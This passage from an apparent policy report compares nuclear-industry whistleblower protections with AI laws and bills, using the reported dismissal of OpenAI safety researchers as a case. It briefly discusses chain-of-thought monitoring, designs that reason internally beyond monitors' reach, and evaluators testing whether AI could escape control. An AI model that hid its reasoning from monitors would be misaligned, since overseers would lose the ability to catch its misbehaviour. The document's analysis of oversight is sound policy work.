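Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code has the same limitation. It forbids employers from adopting rules or policies that prevent staff from reporting suspected violations of law to the government. SB 53 also forbids frontier developers from entering into contracts that prevent covered employees from making reports protected by that section, so a developer cannot avoid the ban by arguing that an individual contract is not a "policy".

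California wage law might also protect an employee's vested equity. An employer may not make her sign away her claims in order to receive wages it already owes her. But whether vested equity counts as wages depends on the kind of equity and how the company granted it, so she could not be confident of this protection.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, would prevent companies from using an employment agreement or policy to waive the rights it creates. It would also stop them from forcing disputes over those rights into private arbitration. If a researcher made a protected report and the company cancelled her equity in response, she could bring a retaliation claim no matter what she had signed.

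The bill's ban on waivers is valuable, but it does not prohibit gag clauses. The company could leave the non-disparagement term in her agreement, and she would have to realise for herself that the company could not lawfully punish her for a protected report. The bill would give her a remedy after the company punished her, whereas under Section 50.7(f) the NRC can penalise a company just for including the term.

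The table compares the five sets of rules. The nuclear column assumes that a report concerns matters within the NRC's responsibilities.

| Exit term | Nuclear rule | SEC rule | SB 53 | Section 12964.5 | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Cannot restrict reports to the NRC | Cannot restrict reports to the SEC on securities violations | Cannot prevent covered reports | Cannot hide unlawful acts | Cannot waive protection for covered reports |
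| Non-disparagement | Same limit | Same limit | Same limit | Must carry an exception for unlawful conduct | Same limit |
| Loss of equity for reporting | Barred | Barred | Probably barred as retaliation | Unclear | Would be retaliation |
| Duty to notify the employer | Almost certainly barred | Barred | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Waiver of awards | No award to waive | Barred | No award to waive | No award to waive | No award to waive |

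None of these laws clearly protects the researcher if she tells a newspaper about a lawful but dangerous decision.

### Does the ban need a licence?

The NRC can suspend a licence over a gag clause, but much of the evidence suggests that a ban would work without this threat. The SEC penalised KBR, BlueLinx and Monolith, none of which needed its licence to employ people. The Labor Department found Polizzi's restriction unenforceable before the NRC had issued its rule. NRC (2007) clarified that the NRC can also fine contractors that hold no licence, although those contractors work for companies that do.

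Contract law alone would be much weaker. A judge can refuse to enforce a gag clause only if somebody brings it to court, and an employee who obeys the clause never will. Reich had this concern about Macktal's agreement. If Altman was right that OpenAI never took back anyone's equity, no court had occasion to decide whether it could, but the threat may still have kept people quiet.

Licensing helped the NRC most in finding the clauses. It could write to the companies it regulated and expect them to search their files, which is how it discovered that Comanche Peak was not an isolated case. Employees could not easily have told the NRC, since many exit agreements and settlements are confidential. A legislature could give an AI regulator the same power without a licensing system. The law could require developers to submit their standard employment and exit agreements each year, report any unusual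 ones, and write to former staff when a term turned out to be unlawful. SB 53 requires developers to tell covered employees about their rights, but not to submit their contracts.

The Labor Department's review of settlements would be a less useful model. It applies only after an employee has filed a complaint, and most of OpenAI's departing staff had not filed one. An AI law would need to cover the agreement a contented employee signs on her last day, because she may not discover she has something to report until a year later.

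The law would also need to settle what happens to the rest of the agreement. After the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the Labor Department could remove Macktal's gag only by rejecting the whole deal and sending him back to court. A researcher might not challenge an unlawful term if she could lose her severance pay by winning. The law could avoid this by striking out the gag and leaving the company's promises to her in place.

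A $130,000 fine would mean little to a frontier developer. The people who complained about OpenAI asked the SEC to consider fining it for each improper agreement, which would at least make the total penalty grow with the number of people silenced.

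## How can safety reports be made without giving away trade secrets?

A nuclear worker can show the NRC almost any document in the plant without giving away a trade secret, because the agency has a right to read it and must keep the commercial information in it confidential. AI researchers have no equivalent agency to report to, and many of the people who could understand their warnings work for non-profits or rival companies.

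In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say they were doing their jobs. Neither side has published enough evidence to show who is right.

### What there is to steal

To get an operating licence, a company gives the NRC a safety analysis report that describes the reactor, its safety systems and how they would behave in an accident. It has to keep the report up to date for as long as the plant runs. Reactor and fuel designers have secrets, such as the computer codes they use to analyse accidents, but a rival who obtained one would still be years away from a working plant. Most concerns staff raise, such as a stuck valve or a skipped test, involve no secrets.

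A frontier developer's main assets are information. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves, could run the model immediately on suitable hardware. A training method may take only a few sentences to explain. Test results can also be sensitive because a record of which questions get a model to help with a weapon shows others how to get that help.

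A researcher rarely needs to hand over a model's weights to report a danger, but she may need to describe its design. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and staff read this "chain of thought" to catch misbehaviour. If a company builds a model that does more of its reasoning internally, where nobody can read it, a researcher might have to describe the design change to explain why the monitoring no longer works. That change could be one of the company's most valuable trade secrets. The OpenAI dispute arose from roughly this problem.

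### How nuclear law handles secrets

Under 10 CFR 50.70, a reactor operator must let the NRC inspect its records, premises and activities. Inspectors based at a plant get "unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". An employee with a concern can therefore tell an inspector which document to read, without having to take it out of the plant. This is probably why the NRC's 1996 policy lacks a trade-secret proviso like the one in the Right to Warn letter.

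A separate rule, 10 CFR 2.390, governs what the public sees. A company that wants the NRC to withhold information must mark the passages and explain in a sworn statement why they are confidential. The NRC considers whether the company has kept the information secret, whether it is available in public sources, and how much a competitor would gain from it. The company normally supplies a second version for publication with the secrets removed. Even if the NRC agrees that something is a trade secret, the agency can publish it if the public's right to understand a decision outweighs the commercial harm. It can also let outsiders, such as the parties to a licensing hearing, read the material under a protective order.

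The NRC has stricter rules for Safeguards Information, which includes details such as how guards would defend a plant against attack. Only people who need it for their work may see it, and they must normally have passed a background check. Anyone who discloses it without permission, including an employee acting alone, can face civil or criminal penalties.

This kind of secrecy keeps the public from learning from reports that the regulator and companies can use. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports of incidents and shares them among operators. It gave copies to the NRC on condition that the agency didn't publish them. An advocacy group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, sued to see them, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled for the NRC, partly because companies might stop volunteering information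 if the government released it.

Nuclear law also gives little protection to an employee who goes to the press. Section 211 doesn't mention journalists. Under related safety and environmental laws, courts and the Labor Department have sometimes protected workers who spoke to reporters, so she might win a retaliation case but couldn't count on it. She could face prosecution for giving a reporter Safeguards Information. She needs the press less than an AI researcher does, because the NRC can read the same documents and act on them, although it was slow to act at Davis-Besse.

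### The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act

A provision of the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 is the closest thing AI staff have to the NRC's arrangement. It gives people immunity under federal and state trade secret law if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

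Suppose a researcher believes her company has hidden an incident that SB 53 required it to report. She can send the technical records to the California attorney general, or take them to her own lawyer for advice, and the company should not be able to win a trade secret case against her. She can also include the secret in a court filing under seal, and if she sues over retaliation, she can use it in that case on similar terms. Her employer is supposed to tell her this in any contract that covers confidential information. If it doesn't, it can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees from her in a case under the Defend Trade Secrets Act.

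The phrase "violation of law" excludes much of what AI staff worry about. If a company has lawfully trained a model that nobody can monitor, an employee has no violation to report, so the immunity doesn't apply. The immunity also doesn't excuse her for opening files she had no right to access.

The immunity also applies only to trade secret claims. It doesn't stop the company from dismissing an employee who reports a safety problem, so she needs a separate law against retaliation. The company could also still try to sue her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Even in a trade secret case, she may have to go through part of the litigation before the immunity helps. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. The judge refused to throw out the case at the start because the employee had not yet established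 the facts that would entitle him to the immunity.

The Act does not include outside evaluators, journalists or colleagues at other companies among the people a researcher can tell. It does cover disclosures made to officials "directly or indirectly", so a researcher who gave a document to an evaluator to pass on to a regulator might argue that the Act protects her, but it would be risky to rely on that argument.

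California's whistleblower laws leave a similar gap. Commenting on the OpenAI case, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, wrote that the law protects whistleblowers in the state who report internally or to the government, but not those who go to private third parties or the press. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, also quotes his view that disclosures to outside safety groups probably shouldn't have legal protection. He has a point, since anyone can found a safety group, and an employee might misjudge whether a group can keep a secret. But the objection is weaker for an evaluator that the company has chosen and bound to confidentiality.

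It is harder to include colleagues at other companies. A flaw in one company's monitoring may well exist at its competitors. In the nuclear industry, the NRC can warn every operator without revealing who reported the problem, and the operators also have their own institute for sharing such warnings. An AI researcher who phoned a friend at a rival company to warn them could give away a trade secret and perhaps help the rival copy the dangerous design.

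### The dismissal of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. Before joining, Korbak and Balesni led a 2025 paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's chain of thought. Their co-authors included people from several leading AI companies. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

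The fullest account of how the researchers lost their jobs is *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal reconstruction in the Hindustan Times. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid AI designs that reason without writing down their steps. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he then gave Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

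At the same time, OpenAI was letting METR, a non-profit that tests whether AI systems could escape human control, investigate the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak, METR's technical contact at OpenAI, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access. Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. METR hired Greenblatt to help read the logs, and Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

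On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused". OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security staff called in the three researchers and others and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them. The three researchers and Greenblatt deny leaking to The Information.

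OpenAI announced on 1 October that it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as The Standard reported. The researchers say it gave them no written explanation. They describe what it told them in person like this:

| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job |
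| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details and never shared company secrets |
| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes |

Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Korbak calls those a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

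OpenAI later broadened its accusation but gave no more detail. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI told NPR all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in The Indian Express (2026), OpenAI referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described. OpenAI denied dismissing them, or anyone else, for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which makes Wang's dismissal particularly hard to understand from outside.

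The day before that statement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies on outside investigators during the Hugging Face inquiry, and that Korbak had tried to follow the policies as they stood. If OpenAI now dismissed people for conduct it had considered normal a month earlier, they argued, everyone else at the company would have to guess what was allowed. They said their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

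They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators and to set out clearly how staff may work with them. They also said that while OpenAI relies on monitoring for safety, it should stop pursuing developments that make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed with the letter about monitoring and remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

Nobody outside the dispute knows what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, or who received it. The Journal reported that the company suspected a leak about the internal designs of its models, while Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The researchers mention a rumour about a board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. OpenAI may have good reasons for its silence, including its former employees'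 privacy and the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers have an obvious interest in presenting their own side favourably.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked for answers by 13 November. OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply, and the lawmakers could not compel one because they were in the minority party.

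### What would the NRC do?

If the three researchers had worked at a nuclear plant, the NRC would first have asked whether they had done anything the law protects. Talking to METR would not have counted by itself, because METR isn't part of the government. But Korbak had complained internally about METR's access, and Balesni had argued to senior colleagues that certain designs were dangerous. Both would probably have been protected. If those actions had contributed even partly to the dismissals, the company would have violated Section 50.7, whether or not the researchers had broken its information rules.

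The public evidence on why OpenAI dismissed the three is mixed. All of them had publicly criticised the direction of AI development shortly before, and Korbak believes he was dismissed for warning about monitoring. But many other OpenAI employees had made similar remarks. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 employees signed the petition for a slower pace that Wang supported. On 11 September, Korbak had posted that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he could say so.

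An NRC investigator could address this problem by comparing the three researchers with other staff. The Journal reported that OpenAI's security team had called in other people too. The investigator could check whether the team found disappearing messages on their phones and whether they kept their jobs. The investigator could also check whether OpenAI had ever disciplined someone for using Signal to discuss work with a person who wasn't a safety researcher. The NRC would have good circumstantial evidence of retaliation if OpenAI had punished only the critics, but the researchers' case would look much weaker if it had dismissed everyone who did the same thing.

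Even if the NRC found the dismissals lawful, it could still act, because it can question an employer about frightened staff without proving retaliation, as it did at the University of Missouri's reactor. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is a party to the dispute, so the NRC would interview the remaining staff itself. If they confirmed his account, the agency could send a chilling effect letter.

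In its statement of 9 October, OpenAI said it still wanted to hear concerns and would be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. That is in the spirit of the NRC's advice, but it won't reassure an engineer much if she doesn't know what her colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could have helped her without discussing any individual by telling all staff which apps they may use with outside evaluators, which subjects are off limits and who can approve an exception.

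American AI regulators have much less access than the NRC. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. OpenAI disputes the allegations, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. A reactor operator that kept answering NRC inspectors as the complaint describes could not expect to keep its licence.

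### Security rules and pretexts

OpenAI has good reason to be strict about information. On 13 October, the US Department of Justice announced charges against one of its engineers, who is accused of planting an audio recording device in its office (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors also allege that he was in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). These are allegations, but companies have to plan for spies among their own staff.

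Secrecy can also improve safety, because if a new design makes models both more capable and harder to monitor, a leak could lead every competitor to copy it. The researchers gave this as a reason they would not have leaked to The Information, because the article undermined their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

A company can use a rule about secrets as a pretext to get rid of a critic, and outsiders will struggle to tell when this has happened because the evidence is itself secret. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah argue that companies that police themselves share only what they want to. They point out that OpenAI dismissed the people who worked with evaluators less than three weeks after promising to open up to those evaluators. Koch's suspicion is unsurprising, since he runs AIWI, which supports whistleblowers.

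In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has said that the supposed leak was a safety document that he had checked for sensitive information and then shared with three outside researchers for comment. He claims that the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Mowshowitz finds this credible in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If so, OpenAI used its secrecy rules to punish an employee for reporting that its secrets were poorly protected.

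Other employees may have shared his view. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, a summary of an NDTV report, describes staff warning management and the board about weaknesses in internal security even before ChatGPT launched in 2022. Some feared that a foreign government could obtain the source code fairly easily because so many employees could read most of it. OpenAI replied that it keeps its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls. Weak security is itself a hazard that staff need to be able to report, and a company that scares them out of reporting it may make its trade secrets easier to steal.

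The threat of theft justifies strict rules, but not vague ones. A spy will ignore any rule, while a conscientious researcher who can't tell what a rule forbids will probably stop talking to evaluators altogether. A precise rule would also help OpenAI show that a dismissal was fair. A company can't anticipate every question that will come up in an inquiry like the Hugging Face one, so it would need to name someone who can answer staff quickly and in writing.

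Even under precise rules, the company still decides what counts as a secret. Anthropic agreed in October to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, but told its employees not to share certain categories of information, including model architectures, for the sensible reason that it considers them likely to leak. Yet if an Anthropic researcher came to believe that a new architecture had made a model impossible to monitor, she couldn't explain why to the METR staff working in her building.

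OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research, on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's description of the terms of its agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so.

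These terms are better than publishing nothing, and they resemble the NRC's practice of publishing a version with the secrets removed. But the NRC makes the company justify each claim of secrecy in a sworn statement, and can reject the claim. Apollo can tell readers that something is missing, but it can't overrule OpenAI's decision to withhold it.

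## Whom do AI whistleblower laws and bills protect, and how?

California protects employees who manage risk at frontier developers, and the European Union protects almost anyone who learns through work that a company has broken the AI Act. Congress has passed no whistleblower law for AI staff. The leading federal bill would protect them much as Section 211 protects nuclear workers, but it will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

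The table compares five laws, with Section 211 as the nuclear benchmark. It leaves out the kind of danger or violation a person must report to be protected, which each law defines differently.

| Law | Who is protected | Whom they can tell | What they must prove | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 211 (nuclear) | Employees of licensees and their contractors | Employer, NRC, Congress | Their report contributed to the harm | Reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages, costs |
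| SB 53 (California) | Employees in risk roles at frontier developers | Supervisors, certain colleagues, the state attorney general, federal authorities | Their report contributed to the harm | Temporary court orders, legal fees, other remedies under state law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Supervisors, colleagues who can act, regulators, law enforcement, Congress | Their report contributed to the harm | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensatory damages, costs |
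| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Supervisors, public bodies | The employer acted because of their report | Reinstatement, back pay, costs, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers and others | The company, public authorities, sometimes the public | They made a report and then suffered harm | Full compensation, with details set by each country |

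Under the first three, an employer can still win with clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Under the EU directive, the employer must justify its action once the worker has shown the two facts in the table.

### SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The law's whistleblower section protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

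This definition leaves out most of the people who build the models. Suppose a company has broken no law but has trained a model that its staff believe could cause a catastrophe. Under SB 53, a researcher whose job is to test the model for dangerous abilities can report the danger to the attorney general, but an engineer who trained the model probably can't, even if she understands the danger better. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. To be covered, a pretraining researcher would have to persuade a court that managing risk was part of the job.

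The law covers only employees, so it does not protect contractors or outside evaluators. SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that California's legislature passed but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risks of the most powerful models.

An older law fills part of the gap. Kodama and Chen point out that section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects any employee in California who reports a suspected violation of state or federal law to a government agency, or to someone in the company who can deal with it. SB 53 makes a large developer's published safety framework binding, so the engineer who trained the model could safely report that her company had skipped a test promised there. She loses protection only when the danger is lawful, but that situation worried the Right to Warn signatories most.

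SB 53 divides the burden of proof as Section 211 does, but it could give the employees it covers relief sooner. A nuclear worker normally has to win a hearing before her employer must take her back. Under SB 53, an employee can ask a court for a temporary order, such as one giving her job back, as soon as there is reasonable cause to believe the company retaliated. When deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The company can't suspend the order by appealing, although it can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

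The law lets the court award legal fees and preserves any other state-law remedies, but unlike the federal bill, it doesn't provide for double back pay. No court seems to have decided a case under the section yet, so it isn't clear how much an employee could recover for lost equity.

### New York and Illinois

Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier developers and takes effect in January 2027, included a section protecting employees. Legislators removed it before passing the bill in June 2025, and the final Act appears to leave employee protection to the state's general whistleblower law.

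That did less damage than it might have in another state, because Section 740 of New York's Labor Law already protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the employer has broken no law. It covers employees in every kind of job, former employees and individual contractors. A pretraining engineer in a company's New York office may therefore have better protection than a colleague doing the same work in San Francisco.

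Unlike nuclear law, Section 740 normally requires an employee to make a good-faith effort to tell her employer before going to a public body. The exceptions include one for an imminent and serious danger.

Sayidali and colleagues single out New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois is another exception. Since January 2025, its general Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report, in good faith, a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Act covers the few AI staff who work in Illinois, whether or not SB 315, the state's law on frontier developers, has a whistleblower section.

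### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate on 15 May 2025. The bill had six sponsors, three from each party. The Institute for Law and AI traces the bill partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements, which helped convince lawmakers that existing law had gaps.

The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It defines an "employer" as any person or business engaged in commerce that pays someone to work, with no threshold for computing power or revenue. A nurse who reported that her hospital was using a dangerous AI system could qualify for protection as easily as a researcher at OpenAI. However, the bill's definition of AI excludes common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors.

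The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect reports about weak security as well as reports about dangers and violations of federal law. For example, an employee could report that a thief or a foreign government might be able to steal an advanced model. Leopold Aschenbrenner says he gave OpenAI's board this kind of warning before the company fired him. A warning to the board would probably count, since the bill covers reports to supervisors and to colleagues with authority to act.

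It does not cover reports to journalists or outside safety groups. It also protects only a "lawful act", so a company could argue that an employee who took files without permission had lost her protection.

#### How its procedure compares with Section 211

Under the bill, an AI employee would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, as a nuclear worker does. But the complaint would follow the procedure Congress created for airline workers (49 U.S.C. § 42121(b)), which differs from Section 211's in several ways.

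| | Section 211 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to complain | 180 days | Apparently 90 days |
| First investigation | 30 days | 60 days |
| Reinstatement after the first finding | Suspended if the employer objects | Probably takes effect at once |
| Move to federal court if there is no final decision | After one year | After 180 days |
| Jury trial | Not mentioned | Guaranteed to either side |
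| Back pay | Single | Double, with interest |
| Refusal to take part in a violation | Protected | Not mentioned |
| Agency that receives a copy of the complaint | NRC | None named |

An employee can sue only if she has already complained to the Labor Department. The bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, and the airline procedure it follows allows 90 days. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes a six-year period for claims, and the National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* refers to a minimum of three years. Both periods appear in the bill, but they apply only to lawsuits. An employee who relied on the six-year period and waited until the fourth month to complain could lose both the complaint and the lawsuit. Congress could fix this with one sentence. In 2010 it raised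 the deadline from 90 to 180 days for corporate whistleblowers, whose complaints follow the same procedure.

Reinstatement would probably work better than it does for nuclear workers. The airline procedure gives an employee her job back while the employer contests the finding, provided the Labor Department's investigators find reasonable cause to believe her. NRC staff wanted this for nuclear workers in 1997 and never got it. These reinstatement orders can be difficult to enforce, though. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a divided federal appeals court refused to uphold an order that would have forced a company to reinstate an employee under one.

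The option to go to court after 180 days may matter more than any of these differences. Nuclear cases once took years at the Labor Department, and the National Whistleblower Center presents the option as protection against such delays. A jury might also sympathise with an employee who warned about a dangerous model. But either side can demand a jury trial, and the bill doesn't guarantee that a federal court would be quick.

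The biggest difference, shown in the last row of the table, is who receives notice of a complaint. The NRC gets a copy of a nuclear worker's complaint and can act on it, and the airline procedure similarly requires notice to the Federal Aviation Administration. The AI bill instead requires notice to the people named in the complaint, including the employer. The complaint would therefore not alert a safety regulator to the hazard, and the employee would have to report it separately.

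### What happened to it in the Senate?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee, chaired by Bill Cassidy. Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he doesn't control when the bill gets a vote. According to Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 whistleblower and AI groups wrote to Cassidy to support the bill.

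In late September 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. The Legal 500 reported that the bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed. No published account seems to name anyone who objected or give a reason.

The blocking of a different AI bill is better documented. On 16 September Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill by John Kennedy that would have required an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first, and feared that an open-ended mandate would affect everything from search engines to medicine. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) counts two AI safety bills that Republican senators stopped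 from moving quickly that month. Neither source establishes that Paul, or any other Republican, objected to the whistleblower bill.

The failure is also a poor measure of the bill's support, because a single senator can stop a request for unanimous consent. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes members of both parties blocking several unrelated bills in the last week before the election campaign. Senators sometimes object because they want something else in return. There was also some reason for optimism, because Congress has passed other recent whistleblower laws unanimously or without controversy, according to an article in the National Law Review.

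The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by then dies, including this one and its House companion, H.R. 3460. Grassley, whose term runs until 2029, could reintroduce it, but it would get a new number and have to go through committee again, and its current sponsors and supporters would need to sign on again.

In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, proposed protections nearly identical to those in the whistleblower bill as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If the final defence bill included them, they would become law even if the whistleblower bill expired. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment was the proposal's best chance of a vote.

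Another legislative package could strengthen or weaken protections for AI staff. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft released in June, included whistleblower protections. Its drafters later split it up, and its rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. According to the office of its co-author, Lori Trahan, the package would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. If that included SB 53's labour provisions, a weak federal replacement could leave California's risk staff with less protection than they have now.

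### The European Union

Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. Each member state applies the directive through national law. To be protected, a worker needs reasonable grounds to believe that her report is true and concerns a breach.

It protects far more people than any of the American laws. Employees, contractors, shareholders, directors, volunteers, trainees, job applicants and people who work for a company's suppliers can qualify if they learned of a breach through work. It also protects colleagues who help them. An employee of a testing firm would therefore have a claim if a developer got her dismissed for reporting what she found in its model.

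A worker can report directly to a public authority, and the European AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has an online tool for this. She can also go to the press in some cases, for example if she has reported the breach and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public faces an imminent danger. An employee in Paris who gives a newspaper evidence of a breach can therefore be protected in circumstances where one in San Francisco would have little or no protection.

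The directive's main weakness for AI is that many of the developers' staff work outside the EU. Most of the leading developers are American, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Kodama and Chen say the protection applies to employees with contracts under EU law. It would help someone at Mistral in France or in an American company's Dublin office, but probably not the California team that trained the company's model.

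Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have also signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or at least its chapter on safety and security. They commit not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about serious risks from their models, if that person learned it while working for them and reasonably believes it. The wording doesn't restrict this to staff in Europe, so a researcher in San Francisco could report through the AI Office's tool and cite the commitment if her employer punished her. She couldn't count on it to win her job back, though, because the Code doesn't create an individual right to sue.

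### What the critics want to change

The most detailed criticism of the federal bill comes from people who support it. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues called it the strongest proposal so far, but said it does nothing about gag clauses until someone has spoken, leaves out people the company doesn't pay, and doesn't clearly cover equity. Most of their detailed proposals had appeared a month earlier in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026). It measures the bill against standards from *AI Whistleblowing Law* (2026), a guide by Ganz and Koch, who also co-wrote the paper.

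They want Congress to copy the SEC's rule on gag clauses and forbid companies from impeding a report in the first place. They would also protect people who report violations of state AI laws, and remove the bill's condition that a company has failed to "appropriately respond" to a danger, because they think it gives employers an easy defence.

The bill protects outside testers from retaliation by their own employer, but not by the developer whose models they test. Suppose a METR employee tells Congress that a developer has hidden a bad test result. If METR fires her for it, the bill protects her. If the developer instead cuts off her access to its models, which could end her project and perhaps her career, she has no claim against the developer because it isn't her employer. Gitau and colleagues would extend protection to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement,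 and let them sue the developer in federal court. This seems the most useful of their changes, since the developers have promised to rely more on outside evaluators. It would not protect an independent researcher who has no such agreement.

They would also state that back pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. They argue that a remedy covering 20% to 30% of the real loss would be inadequate. The bill would do a little better because it doubles back pay. If half an engineer's pay is cash, twice the cash equals her full pay. But this would not compensate her for growth in the value of the shares she lost, which can be worth much more than her salary. An express rule would also spare her a long argument about whether back pay includes shares. In *Shah v. Skillz*,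 a California appeals court held that stock options were not wages.

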